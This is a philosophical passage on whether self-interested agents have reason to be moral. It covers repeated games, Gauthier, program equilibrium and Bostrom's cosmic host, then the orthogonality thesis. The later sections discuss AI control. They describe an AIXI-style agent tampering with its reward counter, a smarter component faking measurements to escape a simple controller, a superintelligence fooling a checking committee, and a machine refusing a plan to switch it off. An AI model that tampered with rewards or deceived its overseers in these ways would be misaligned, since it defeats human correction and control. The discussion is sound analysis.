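Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at 0.98 times the same payoff now. At the start of the cycle, going along with the arrangement is worth about 53.4 to Ann, while refusing is worth 50, since she would get 1 in every round. So she does better by letting Bob exploit her in five rounds out of eight, and she has no reason to cheat in the other three. The arrangement isn't wasteful either, because no alternative would make Ann better off without making Bob worse off. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium,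 so patience and good reasoning don't even guarantee cooperation.

The folk theorem therefore explains how a moral code could survive among selfish people, but also how an oppressive one could. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* similarly argues that reciprocity in general makes many outcomes possible but is not enough by itself to predict which of them people will reach.

Players may fail to reach a good equilibrium even if they can talk first, as Binmore shows with a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters, Adam and Eve, get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 2 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, but both hunters prefer the first. If they have always hunted hares, Adam can't reassure Eve by promising to switch to the stag. He wants her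 to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do, because her choice raises his payoff from 0 to 4 if he hunts the stag and from 2 to 3 if he hunts hares. He would make the same promise in either case, so she learns nothing from it.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

Binmore thinks people evolved a sense of fairness to deal with this problem of choice in small matters, such as who goes through a door first, who gets a parking space and who washes the dishes tonight. Any of several arrangements would work, as long as everyone expects the same one. Neither side of the road is the correct one to drive on, but drivers in France keep to the right and drivers in Japan to the left because they expect others to do the same. Binmore thinks our ancestors were fair for much the same reason.

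Binmore also explains why fairness takes the form it does. John Rawls asked what social arrangements people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. Binmore thinks this describes, in a stylised way, how fairness norms actually work, and he traces it to the sharing of food. A vampire bat that goes several nights without blood will die, and bats feed hungry roostmates who have fed them before, including unrelated ones. Two foragers making a similar pact would not know who would be unlucky on a given day, so each would want the unlucky one to get a reasonable share. Binmore guesses that humans, used to imagining themselves as their own unlucky future selves and to counting the interests of relatives, came to imagine themselves in a stranger's position too.

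To compare positions behind the veil, people need a rate for trading one person's gains against another's. Binmore calls these rates "social indices". If the indices for two people are 2 and 1, a fair division of a gain of nine units gives them six and three, provided no outside power enforces the deal. If one does, he argues, the result is utilitarian and maximises a weighted total. People pick up the indices by imitating those they admire, so the indices differ between cultures and reflect who has power. On this account, fairness helps people settle on one of the many ways of balancing power, but doesn't replace power with something better.

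Robert Sugden, the economist who replied to Binmore's lecture, accepted the evolutionary approach but doubted the rest of the theory. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrives first goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he resents people who break it, but he doesn't imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. He suggests that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and to apply elsewhere. Binmore answered that Rawls had noticed something real about human fairness. That is an empirical claim, and the crossroads example at least shows that a rule can come to seem fair without such a bargain. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), Herbert Gintis objected that folk-theorem equilibria lack dynamic stability when there are several players, so groups would not reliably stay at them. He also argued that evolution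 gave human beings emotions that make them embrace social norms.

Each of these accounts describes how creatures like us came to have moral feelings, but none gives an argument that would move an agent without those feelings, so it matters little for deriving values which of them is right about the history. Binmore says so himself. He regards his hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing, and thinks everyone else's hopes have the same standing.

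### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. He lets people want whatever they like and doesn't assume that they care about each other. He also wants the constraint to hold in a single encounter, where nobody can retaliate later.

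He starts from the fact that people who each try directly to get the most for themselves often all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He calls such people straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser is willing to do its part in a fair joint plan, even when it could gain by cheating, as long as it expects enough others to do theirs that it will end up better off than if nobody cooperated. When others look likely to cheat, it defects as a straightforward maximiser would.

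To say what counts as fair, Gauthier imagines a bargain. Suppose Ann and Bob can get ten cartloads of firewood by working together and none by working alone. Ann could use all ten, but Bob has room for only four, and each of them values every cartload they can use equally. For each possible division, Gauthier asks what fraction of their best possible gain each person gives up, and he picks the division that makes the larger fraction as small as possible. Here that gives both the same fraction of their best possible gain, about 7.1 cartloads for Ann and 2.9 for Bob. Because he compares fractions of each person's own gain, he doesn't need to claim that a unit of Ann's utility equals a unit of Bob's.

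Other theorists recommend different bargains. John Nash's better-known solution chooses the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. That gives Ann six cartloads and Bob four, since 6 × 4 is 24, while Gauthier's division gives 7.1 × 2.9, or about 20. Ann therefore prefers Gauthier's rule and Bob prefers Nash's. Each rule follows from plausible conditions, so two selfish people who agree that they should cooperate could still disagree about the terms without either making an obvious mistake.

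### How well agents must recognise one another

Even if the terms are settled, a constrained maximiser needs to be able to tell cooperators from cheats, or the cheats will exploit it. Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that they can judge one another's dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

He works out how reliable these judgments have to be. Suppose exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3, and being the victim 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it misjudges the other and gets exploited with probability q. Otherwise, in both kinds of meeting, neither cooperates.

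Everyone can count on 1/3 from not cooperating. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when it successfully cooperates, which happens with probability rp, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains a further 2/3 when it exploits someone, with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
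- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving the q terms to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers (r = 1/2), they do better than cheats only when the ratio of their chance of recognising each other to their chance of being exploited by a cheat is above 3. Suppose they recognise each other two times in three and a cheat exploits them one time in five. The ratio is then 3.3, and they expect a payoff of about 0.411, against 0.400 for the cheats. If a cheat exploits them one time in four, the ratio drops to 2.7 and the cheats do better, with 0.417 against 0.403.

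The condition is much harder to meet when honest people are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, successful recognition has to be more than 11 times as likely as exploitation, and if they make up a hundredth, more than 101 times. Even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser, it has to be more than twice as likely. So whether honesty benefits someone depends on how many other people are honest, and an honest person among cheats may be worse off.

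Gauthier's argument also depends on how well people can pretend to be honest. Cheats gain from making q larger, so they have a reason to practise looking honest, and honest people have a reason to get better at spotting them. The argument works only if honest people keep spotting cheats often enough. That may happen in a village where people have known each other for years, but the argument gives a skilled impostor no reason to become honest.

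In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Maarten Franssen (1994) improved the model by allowing for constrained maximisers who exploit each other by accident. He argued that Gauthier's reasoning still works only for a single agent entering a population that follows fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they all choose, so an agent can't use the formula until it knows how the others have decided. If agents recognise each other's dispositions reasonably well, "everyone constrained" and "everyone straightforward" can both be stable, so the agents again face the problem of choosing an equilibrium.

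### Danielson's programmed players

Peter Danielson, a philosopher sympathetic to Gauthier, tested ideas like these by writing players as computer programs and setting them against each other. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) describes players with moral constraints that do better than amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, though the most successful kind was not the one Gauthier proposed.

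Gauthier's player is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson introduced a *reciprocal* cooperator, which cooperates only when it has to in order to get the other's cooperation. The difference appears when either of them meets an innocent who cooperates with everybody. The conditional cooperator cooperates, and the reciprocal cooperator defects, because the innocent will cooperate anyway. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one meeting with each kind of player, including its own kind, the row player gets:

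| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Unconditional defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better than Gauthier's player against the innocents and exactly as well against everyone else. If successful players multiply, the innocents decline and this advantage shrinks with them, but Gauthier's player never does better. Danielson called one of his chapters "A Moral Monster?", which is a fair question. Most people think that someone who will never hit back deserves at least as much consideration as someone who will, but an agent that is constrained only for the sake of its own payoff has no reason to agree.

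A selfish agent would rather leave it to others to police those who exploit innocents, because each refusal to deal with an exploiter lowers the agent's own payoff from 3 to 1. This is a problem for any attempt to rescue Gauthier by adding that constrained maximisers refuse such deals.

### Programs that read each other

Danielson's players had to find out how the others would respond. If the players are computer programs, they might read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) used the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In his version of a game, each player submits a program, every program receives the others' code, and then the programs make the moves.

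When players submit programs to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, one option is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single encounter, where there is no threat of later punishment. This is consistent with the usual analysis of the prisoner's dilemma because the players are now choosing programs, and each player's choice affects what the other's program does.

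This program defects against any program that differs from it by even one character, including one that would have behaved in the same way. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this problem using mathematical logic. Their best-known program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have enough time to search, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This reasoning can itself be proved from the programs'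 code, so the theorem applies, and there is a proof for both programs to find.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program that runs the other program and copies what it does. To stop two such programs from running each other forever, it sometimes cooperates without running the other program, say one time in twenty. A program that always defects against it would then get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

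These results remove much of Gauthier's difficulty about recognition, but only for agents that can inspect each other's code and be sure it is the code that will run. The difficulty of choice remains, because Tennenholtz proved that his program games have their own folk theorem. Ann's program could always cooperate while Bob's cooperates with a probability of 3/8, each on condition that the other's code is as expected. Ann then gets about 1.1 on average and Bob about 4.2, as in the lopsided repeated game, and neither gains by submitting a different program. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as very brittle and study programs that run their opponents' programs and so treat any two that act alike in the same way. This improves reliability but doesn't affect whether an innocent is treated decently.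 Barasz and colleagues' paper includes a program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's player does.

### Is it rational to keep the bargain?

Parfit objected that even if a cooperative disposition pays, the acts it leads to may be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber can see that threats no longer affect him. The man had good reason to take the drug, even though his ravings under its influence are irrational.

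The same could be true of Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The buyer benefits from being someone who pays, but once the goods have arrived, paying costs it 6 and gets it nothing more. Gauthier first answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit replied with a case about two people on a desert island. One has made himself unable to give in to threats, so that the other will never bother to make any. Then, through bad luck, the other threatens anyway to kill them both with a bomb unless he is given some coconuts. Gauthier's first answer implies that it would be rational to keep the coconuts and die.

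Gauthier later changed his account to say that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still does better by carrying it out than it would have done without the plan. The buyer passes this test, because after paying it is 4 better off than if it had never made the deal. An agent whose threat has failed doesn't pass, because carrying out the threat leaves it worse off than if it had never made the threat. This view is more attractive, but a strict maximiser will still ask why it should compare paying with never having made the deal, rather than with keeping the money.

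How much this matters depends on the theory's purpose. If an agent can rewrite its goals and show others the result, it will keep its bargains whether or not philosophers call this rational. But Gauthier also wanted to convince a person who has already received the goods and is deciding whether to take a safe chance to cheat. He can only tell this person that someone known to cheat when it is safe wouldn't have received the goods. The person can accept this and still cheat, because nobody knew that about them.

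Gauthier derives morality from a hypothetical bargain that nobody has actually made. Suppose a shopkeeper would have sold his stock at half price last year in return for an interest-free loan. Nobody offered him one, and he has no reason to sell at half price now. If he should still keep to the moral terms he would have accepted in an imaginary bargain, Gauthier has to explain why that bargain is different. Gauthier suggests that keeping to such terms makes society as much like a voluntary association as it can be, but an agent that only wants to count sand need not care what society is like.

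People in experiments often behave as if they owed something. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the trust game, in which one player starts with $100 and can give some away. The experimenter triples what they give and passes it to a second player, who can send some back. If the first player gives $50 and the second returns $75 of the $150, they finish with $125 and $75. A second player who cares only about money would return nothing, so a first player who expects this would give nothing. But real players generally give in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think this is largely because many people feel it is wrong to take the money and return none of it.

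They want machines to take account of this, and note that the usual methods of solving games assume that each agent pursues only the utility it already has. One method that Conitzer had helped develop solves the game, changes the second player's preferences so that he wants the first player to get back at least what she gave, and solves the game again. This produces better behaviour, but only because the researchers put in the idea that the second player owes her something. They also point out that a standard game diagram doesn't show the difference between letting a runaway train kill one person and diverting it so that it kills another, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to add that too.

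### Those with nothing to trade

All of these arguments give an agent a reason to treat others well when those others can reward or harm the agent. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker than us that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would have no duties of justice towards them, and they could own no property that we had to respect.

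Repeated interaction doesn't give a self-interested player a reason to share if he is strong enough to take more without being punished. For example, a herder and a much stronger neighbour can share a valley and get 3 a year each. The neighbour could instead drive the herder out and get 4 a year, and the herder can't prevent this or punish him for it. However patient the neighbour is, he does better with 4 every year than with 3. In the terms of the folk theorem, the herder can't hold him below 4, so no equilibrium gives him 3.

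Partial weakness has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game between stronger and weaker players in which mutual defection paid €0.10 a round, and every player could normally be sure of at least that much. In one version, a weaker player could end up inactive and earn nothing, which lowered the weaker players' guaranteed minimum to zero. Fair equilibria still existed, but the range of equilibria now extended to worse outcomes for the weaker players.

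Gauthier tries to limit what the strong can gain from their strength. He requires that, before any bargaining begins, nobody improve their position by making another person's worse, a condition he calls the Lockean proviso. In his example, masters agree to stop using force, and in return their slaves agree to go on serving them voluntarily. Gauthier thinks the deal can't last, because once the force is gone the former slaves have no reason to honour terms that only force made attractive.

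That is a good argument when the masters need willing workers and can't easily go back to using force. If they can, the former slaves know they will be forced to work again when they stop. The proviso also applies only between people who expect to gain by cooperating. The neighbour in the valley has nothing to gain from the herder, so he has no reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier recognises that a morality of mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities, because they contribute nothing to the bargain.

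A defender can point out that the weak often have people who care about them. Parents love children who can't yet repay them, and anyone who harms a neighbour's dog will have to deal with the neighbour. The strong may also grow old and weak, which gives them a reason to support rules that protect the weak. Both points are true and explain a lot of decent behaviour. But the dog is safe only because somebody happens to love it, and a rich, healthy person who could pay for guards in old age would have little need for those rules.

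Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect the herder, since nobody behind it knows whether he will be the herder or the neighbour. But the real neighbour knows who he is. He will be moved by what he would have chosen behind the veil only if he already cares about impartiality, which is the value the argument was supposed to derive. Hume himself relied on humane feeling, which would keep the herder safe if the neighbour had it, but game theory can't produce that feeling in a neighbour who lacks it.

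### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a kind of cooperation that doesn't depend on rewards or punishment. In a 1983 magazine column, he argued that two perfectly rational players in the same position, each knowing that the other is rational, must reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so he concluded that both should cooperate. He called players who reason this way "superrational".

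Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice was used against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators won $3 each and two defectors won $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator won $5 and the cooperator won nothing. If everyone had cooperated, they would have won $57 each. Instead, fourteen defected and won $43 each, and the six who cooperated won $15 each. Hofstadter was disappointed, but a friend who expected this result had a clear reason to defect.

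Binmore rejects any argument of this form. In his view, the payoffs in a game record what a player would choose if she knew what the other was going to do, so a player in a prisoner's dilemma would, by definition, defect either way. He singles out Kant's version of the argument and calls such reasoning magical because it treats one player's choice as if it could bring about the other's.

The best case for superrationality relies on the players thinking alike, not on any such influence. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability c that the other will make the same choice as she does. She can expect 3c if she cooperates and 1 × c + 5 × (1 − c), or 5 − 4c, if she defects. Cooperating looks better when 3c is greater than 5 − 4c, which happens when c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Someone playing against an exact copy of herself could be nearly certain of a match. But this calculation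 treats her own choice as evidence about the other's, and philosophers disagree about whether she should do that. Those who think she should consider only what her choice *causes* say she should defect even against her copy.

On either view, superrationality does not directly help the herder. He and his neighbour are in different positions, and the herder can't take anything from the neighbour or give him anything. The argument can help the herder only if the neighbour thinks about somebody stronger than himself. Suppose driving the herder out is worth 1 to the neighbour, but he believes there is a 20 per cent chance that an even stronger stranger will arrive, and he would lose 10 if the stranger took the valley. If he takes his own mercy as evidence that a stranger who reasons similarly would also show mercy, and this evidence raises the probability of the stranger's mercy by k, then sparing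 the herder is worth 0.2 × k × 10, or 2k. He should spare the herder if k is greater than 1/2.

The argument requires a lot from one neighbour's decision about one herder. It gives a neighbour no reason to spare the herder if he is sure that nobody is stronger than he is. Even a neighbour who accepts the argument may conclude that the strong should spare creatures like himself, a rule that includes herders but could easily leave out sheep.

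### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom considers this kind of reasoning at the scale of the universe in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" of beings or groups of beings whose preferences and agreements shape what happens at that scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere, superintelligent machines, whoever is running a simulation we live in, or something like a god. Members of the host could have reached shared norms, and some might have done so without contact, by working out what others like them would agree to.

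Bostrom argues that if such norms exist, humans may have both moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent machines that respect them. A machine designed to pursue only human interests, however much this harms everyone else, might be like a newcomer who ignores local customs. He recommends humility because humanity would be a very junior member of this community.

The idea could supply what was missing in the valley. A machine far stronger than any human on Earth might still be weak compared with the host, so it might have a selfish reason to treat humans the way it wanted stronger beings to treat it. It wouldn't have to care about humans for their own sake. Even a machine that counted sand could reason like this to protect its counting.

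The argument needs several assumptions, and Bostrom puts much of it tentatively. The host must exist and have norms about how a new machine treats its makers. The machine must be able to work out roughly what those norms are, with little or no contact. It must also think that respecting them affects how the host will treat it, either because the host can observe it or because the machine accepts the sort of reasoning that superrationality requires. A machine that doubts any of these assumptions will give the possible reward less weight, and may prefer a guaranteed gain on Earth.

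The host's norms would also have to be good. If its members reached them by bargaining, the norms would reflect what each member could offer or threaten, and the folk theorem allows a very wide range of results. Members that had never been in contact would find it even harder than Adam and Eve to settle on the same one. They might have agreed to protect weak civilisations, perhaps because each was once weak, but they might equally have agreed to respect one another's territory and let each member do as it likes with whoever lives there.

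## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Arguments about consistency and bargaining may give a machine whose only goal is to count sand no reason to change that goal. This would hardly matter if such a machine had to be stupid, but according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it could be as intelligent as any other.

### Bostrom's thesis and Hume

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He claims that an agent could have more or less any combination of the two. For example, a highly intelligent agent could be devoted to counting grains of sand, and a machine with little intelligence could be devoted to ending poverty.

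He allows a few exceptions. An agent with very little memory couldn't hold a very complicated goal. We can say an agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and this may take some processing power. An intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Whether an agent with a given goal survives can also depend on its environment. If a powerful inspector destroyed every machine that counts sand for its own sake, no sand-counter would last long there, however intelligent, but one could still survive elsewhere. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates a strong version of the thesis, which covers every environment, from a weak one, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination of intelligence and goal. Its counterexamples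 apply only to the strong version.

Hume's view that reason alone doesn't motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves.

Suppose that anyone who believes suffering is bad feels some pull to prevent it. The machine might have this belief and feel the pull, but have a much stronger desire to count sand. Or it might never form the belief, if excellent planning doesn't require it. To predict what humans do, it would have to know that they think suffering is bad, but it could know this without sharing that belief, as an atheist can know what Catholics believe about the Mass. Or the machine might have nothing that resembles a human belief or desire. It might search through possible actions and perform whichever one leads to the highest count.

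Philosophers who think that moral understanding outweighs every other desire will reject the first suggestion, and those who think that any deep understanding of the world brings moral understanding with it will reject the second. The third avoids both objections only if such a process could be highly intelligent, which is the point in dispute. The thesis needs more direct support, which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, tried to provide.

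### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong admits near the start of *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. He also sets aside goals that are too complex to hold. No agent could get anything done with a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check what it was.

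Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the ones he excludes. He focuses on high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent. He doesn't claim that one could change an existing agent's goal without affecting its intelligence.

"Can exist" might mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build one. Armstrong argues directly for the theoretical claim. He says his results don't prove the thesis for agents we could build, but he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their possible final goals.

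He also defines goals loosely. In his definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream wherever you put it has making ice cream as one of its goals. Several of his arguments depend on this definition.

### An agent that accepts any reward

His first argument uses AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as an agent that can start in any unknown environment that a computer program could generate. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward.

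AIXI treats every such program as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it observes, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two programs fit its observations so far. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. The first program gets four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever. If it gets no reward, it drops the second program and switches to the left lever.

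No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments using these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can still do better in particular environments. For example, if the first program is correct, an agent that always pulls the left lever will do better than AIXI.

AIXI's calculation doesn't depend on what the reward is for. An engineer could connect the reward to a device that counts grains of sand or to one that counts vaccinated children, and AIXI would plan equally well. So in theory, at least one supremely intelligent agent could have any goal that someone can measure and turn into a reward.

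A reader of *General purpose intelligence*, a draft that Armstrong posted online, objected that AIXI pursues the reward rather than the sand itself. If it could get a higher number by tampering with the counting device, it would do that and leave the beach alone. The reader added that this problem is hard to fix. AIXI's hypotheses describe the world in many different ways, and some may contain nothing we would recognise as a grain of sand, so nobody can simply tell it to value sand. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published version refers to measurable goals.

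Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, removed part of this restriction. Their generalised AIXI can have any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for it. They need continuity because a goal that depends only on what happens in the infinitely long run may have no best policy. Such an agent could value surprise without anyone sending it a reward for being surprised. But its utility function still scores only its actions and observations, so two histories that look identical to it have the same value, even if the actual amount of sand differed.

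AIXI is also impossible to run, because no computer can carry out the calculation. There are computable approximations, but they need enormous computing power.

### A designer with unlimited resources

Armstrong imagines asking an impossible agent, something like AIXI, to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve a goal, G. With its unlimited intelligence, the agent would find the most effective machine for achieving G.

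This assumes that the best feasible machine for G is a good one. If efficient machines with goal G were impossible, even an unlimited designer would have to settle for a poor one, just as the best engineer can't build a perpetual motion machine. Armstrong replies that anyone who claims such machines are impossible must also believe that no evolutionary pressure or training could ever produce one, that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one, and that a rich society highly motivated to achieve G couldn't achieve it.

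Armstrong derives all these beliefs from the claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. But the last one looks hard to accept. If the government of a rich country had an overwhelming reason to count the sand on Boracay, it would hire people to do it, and nobody would expect its officials to become stupid. A critic could reply that the officials would be doing it for their salaries, and that wanting to count sand for its own sake might be different. By Armstrong's definition, the society still has the goal, because it would end up with a count from almost any starting position. But the critic may reasonably think this definition leaves out what makes a goal final.

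### Machines that people could build

Armstrong considers machines with roughly human abilities separately. If engineers built one with an explicit utility function, they could replace that function with another. But neural networks, like human brains, have no separate utility function to replace, so he looks for arguments that don't require one.

He points to the range of human motives, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers. He thinks that if people can build human-level machines at all, they could build one with any goal that some human has had. The clearest case is a digital copy of that person's brain.

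Armstrong then tries to go further, using the fact that people will do almost anything at gunpoint. A hostage ordered to stack chairs will think hard about stacking chairs, although her final goal is to stay alive. He suggests putting the gunman and the hostage into one program. A simple component measures progress towards G and can punish or erase a cleverer component whose only goal is to survive, so the program as a whole pursues G.

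This method works only while the simple component controls the intelligent one. The intelligent component will try to take control, for example by faking the measurements, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to succeed. The method therefore becomes less reliable as the machine becomes more intelligent. Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis "seems the most vulnerable" for superhuman machines.

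### Joining a modest agent to an Oracle

Armstrong's argument about superhuman machines uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would happen if they took a given action. A human-level machine with goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best achieves G.

Suppose the machine has three ways to count sand over the next ten years. The Oracle predicts that hiring fishermen to count by hand would get 20 million grains counted, building a mechanical sorter would get 5 billion, and founding a robotics company would get 900 billion. The machine only has to compare these three numbers to act with the Oracle's foresight. Together they are a superintelligent agent that counts sand. We can make one with a different goal by replacing the machine and keeping the Oracle.

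The modest machine still has to generate the options. If a plan has twenty steps with ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and asking the Oracle about all of them, at a million per second, would take about three million years. It would be better to ask the Oracle which plan gives the highest count, but then the Oracle has to search for plans as well as predict their results, and it has to do so for any goal.

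So the argument needs an Oracle that helps whoever is asking. Someone who believes that every superintelligence will come to care about morality would expect the Oracle to lie to a poisoner or refuse to answer him. Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and compare them. It would be strange if a machine had this general skill only while it had certain goals. That is a good reason to think Oracles are possible, and probably the most convincing point in his paper. But it supports the thesis just as well without an Oracle, so the Oracle adds less than it seems to.

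Armstrong suggests further tricks for getting a superintelligence to pursue G. A committee of human-level machines could check everything it did and allow only what served G. Or people could promise a superintelligence that loves humans some great benefit if it pursues G for a day, turn it off that evening, and do the same with a fresh copy the next morning. He admits that these may not work. The committee fails if the superintelligence can always fool it, and the loving machine would presumably refuse if it guessed what was going on. But he argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that *every* such method would fail.

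### Designers who see it coming

Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could be false of the superintelligent machines people build. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that none of these machines could have. Convergence is the claim that they would all have one of a set of goals smaller than the present range of human motives. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but people who expect a superintelligence to be moral are usually thinking of convergence.

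His main argument against convergence is that it would have to happen even when people were trying to prevent it. Suppose a gang wants a superintelligence that will help it rob banks, and suspects that very intelligent machines turn honest. The gang could test every new version and let the ones that still want to rob banks design the next. It could also keep each machine just below the level at which honesty appears and link thousands of them together. If convergence is true, all of these efforts will fail, and so will similar efforts for the vast majority of other goals, even when the designers know that convergence is a danger.

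The argument assumes that the machines will want to keep their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. The argument also assumes that the gang could avoid whatever causes convergence without giving up intelligence. A reader of Armstrong's draft questioned this and suggested that a machine might be able to improve itself beyond a certain level only if it has "philosophical ability", meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise. If that ability also leads any agent that has it to decide that one particular goal is right, the gang can't build a superintelligence that robs banks for them.

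Armstrong replied that he meant to show that convergence is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. He asked why philosophical ability should have this effect when nobody would expect mathematical ability to have it. The reader answered that how to make decisions and what to aim at are both questions about what one ought to do, and that agents who can reason about the first also tend to reason about the second. Another reader pointed out that humans may do this only because they aren't clear about what they want. An agent that knew its goal wouldn't achieve it any better by finding a less arbitrary one. The suggestion describes a way convergence could happen but gives little reason to expect it.

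Armstrong also asks why designers who fail to produce the goals they intended should all produce the same ones. Accidents and faulty programming might instead produce a wider range of goals than anyone intended. This is a fair point about random errors, but a shared bias could lead designers to err in the same direction. He concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker, because some kinds of goal might be impossible even if most are not.

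### From possible to likely

Four claims about the brilliant sand-counter are easy to confuse:

- It is possible, meaning that neither logic nor physics rules it out.
- People could build it, perhaps with the help of other machines.
- It would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent machine with some other goal.
- People who build superintelligent machines are likely to end up with something like it.

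Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a weak form of the thesis, which is also about possibility, and a strong form. To explain the strong form, he imagines that an alien offers to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be if the alien paid us. It wouldn't need to be twisted or inefficient, and its only difficulty would be making the paperclips.

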